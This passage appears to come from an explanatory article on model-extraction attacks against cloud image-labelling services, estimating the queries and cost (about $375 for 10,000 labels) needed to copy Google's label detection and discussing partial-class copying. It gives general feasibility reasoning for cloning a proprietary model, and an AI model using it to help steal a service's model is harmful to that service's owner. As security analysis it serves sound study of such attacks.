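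Copying a general service such as Google's label detection would be a much larger task than any of these. *CloudLeak* used 25 queries for each of its 102 kinds of flower. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 labels would take 250,000 queries, which would cost about $375 at Google's prices. The fee is affordable, but the copier would also have to find 25 suitable pictures for every label, including the rare ones. Random photographs would not be enough, because the service would return "sky" and "person" thousands of times and would never return some of the other labels.

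A general service can also return several labels for one picture, so each query may reveal more than it would in a ten-class experiment. But two models might agree on "flower" and disagree on "tulip", and the usual definition of fidelity has no rule for counting such partial agreement.

Laboratory results are a better guide to copying part of a service than to copying all of it. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which, with the same number of queries, a substitute that copied only some of a classifier's classes did better than one that copied them all. Someone copying only ten dog breeds from a service with 10,000 labels has a task much closer to CIFAR-10, although the pictures are larger and the breeds look more alike than cats and trucks do.
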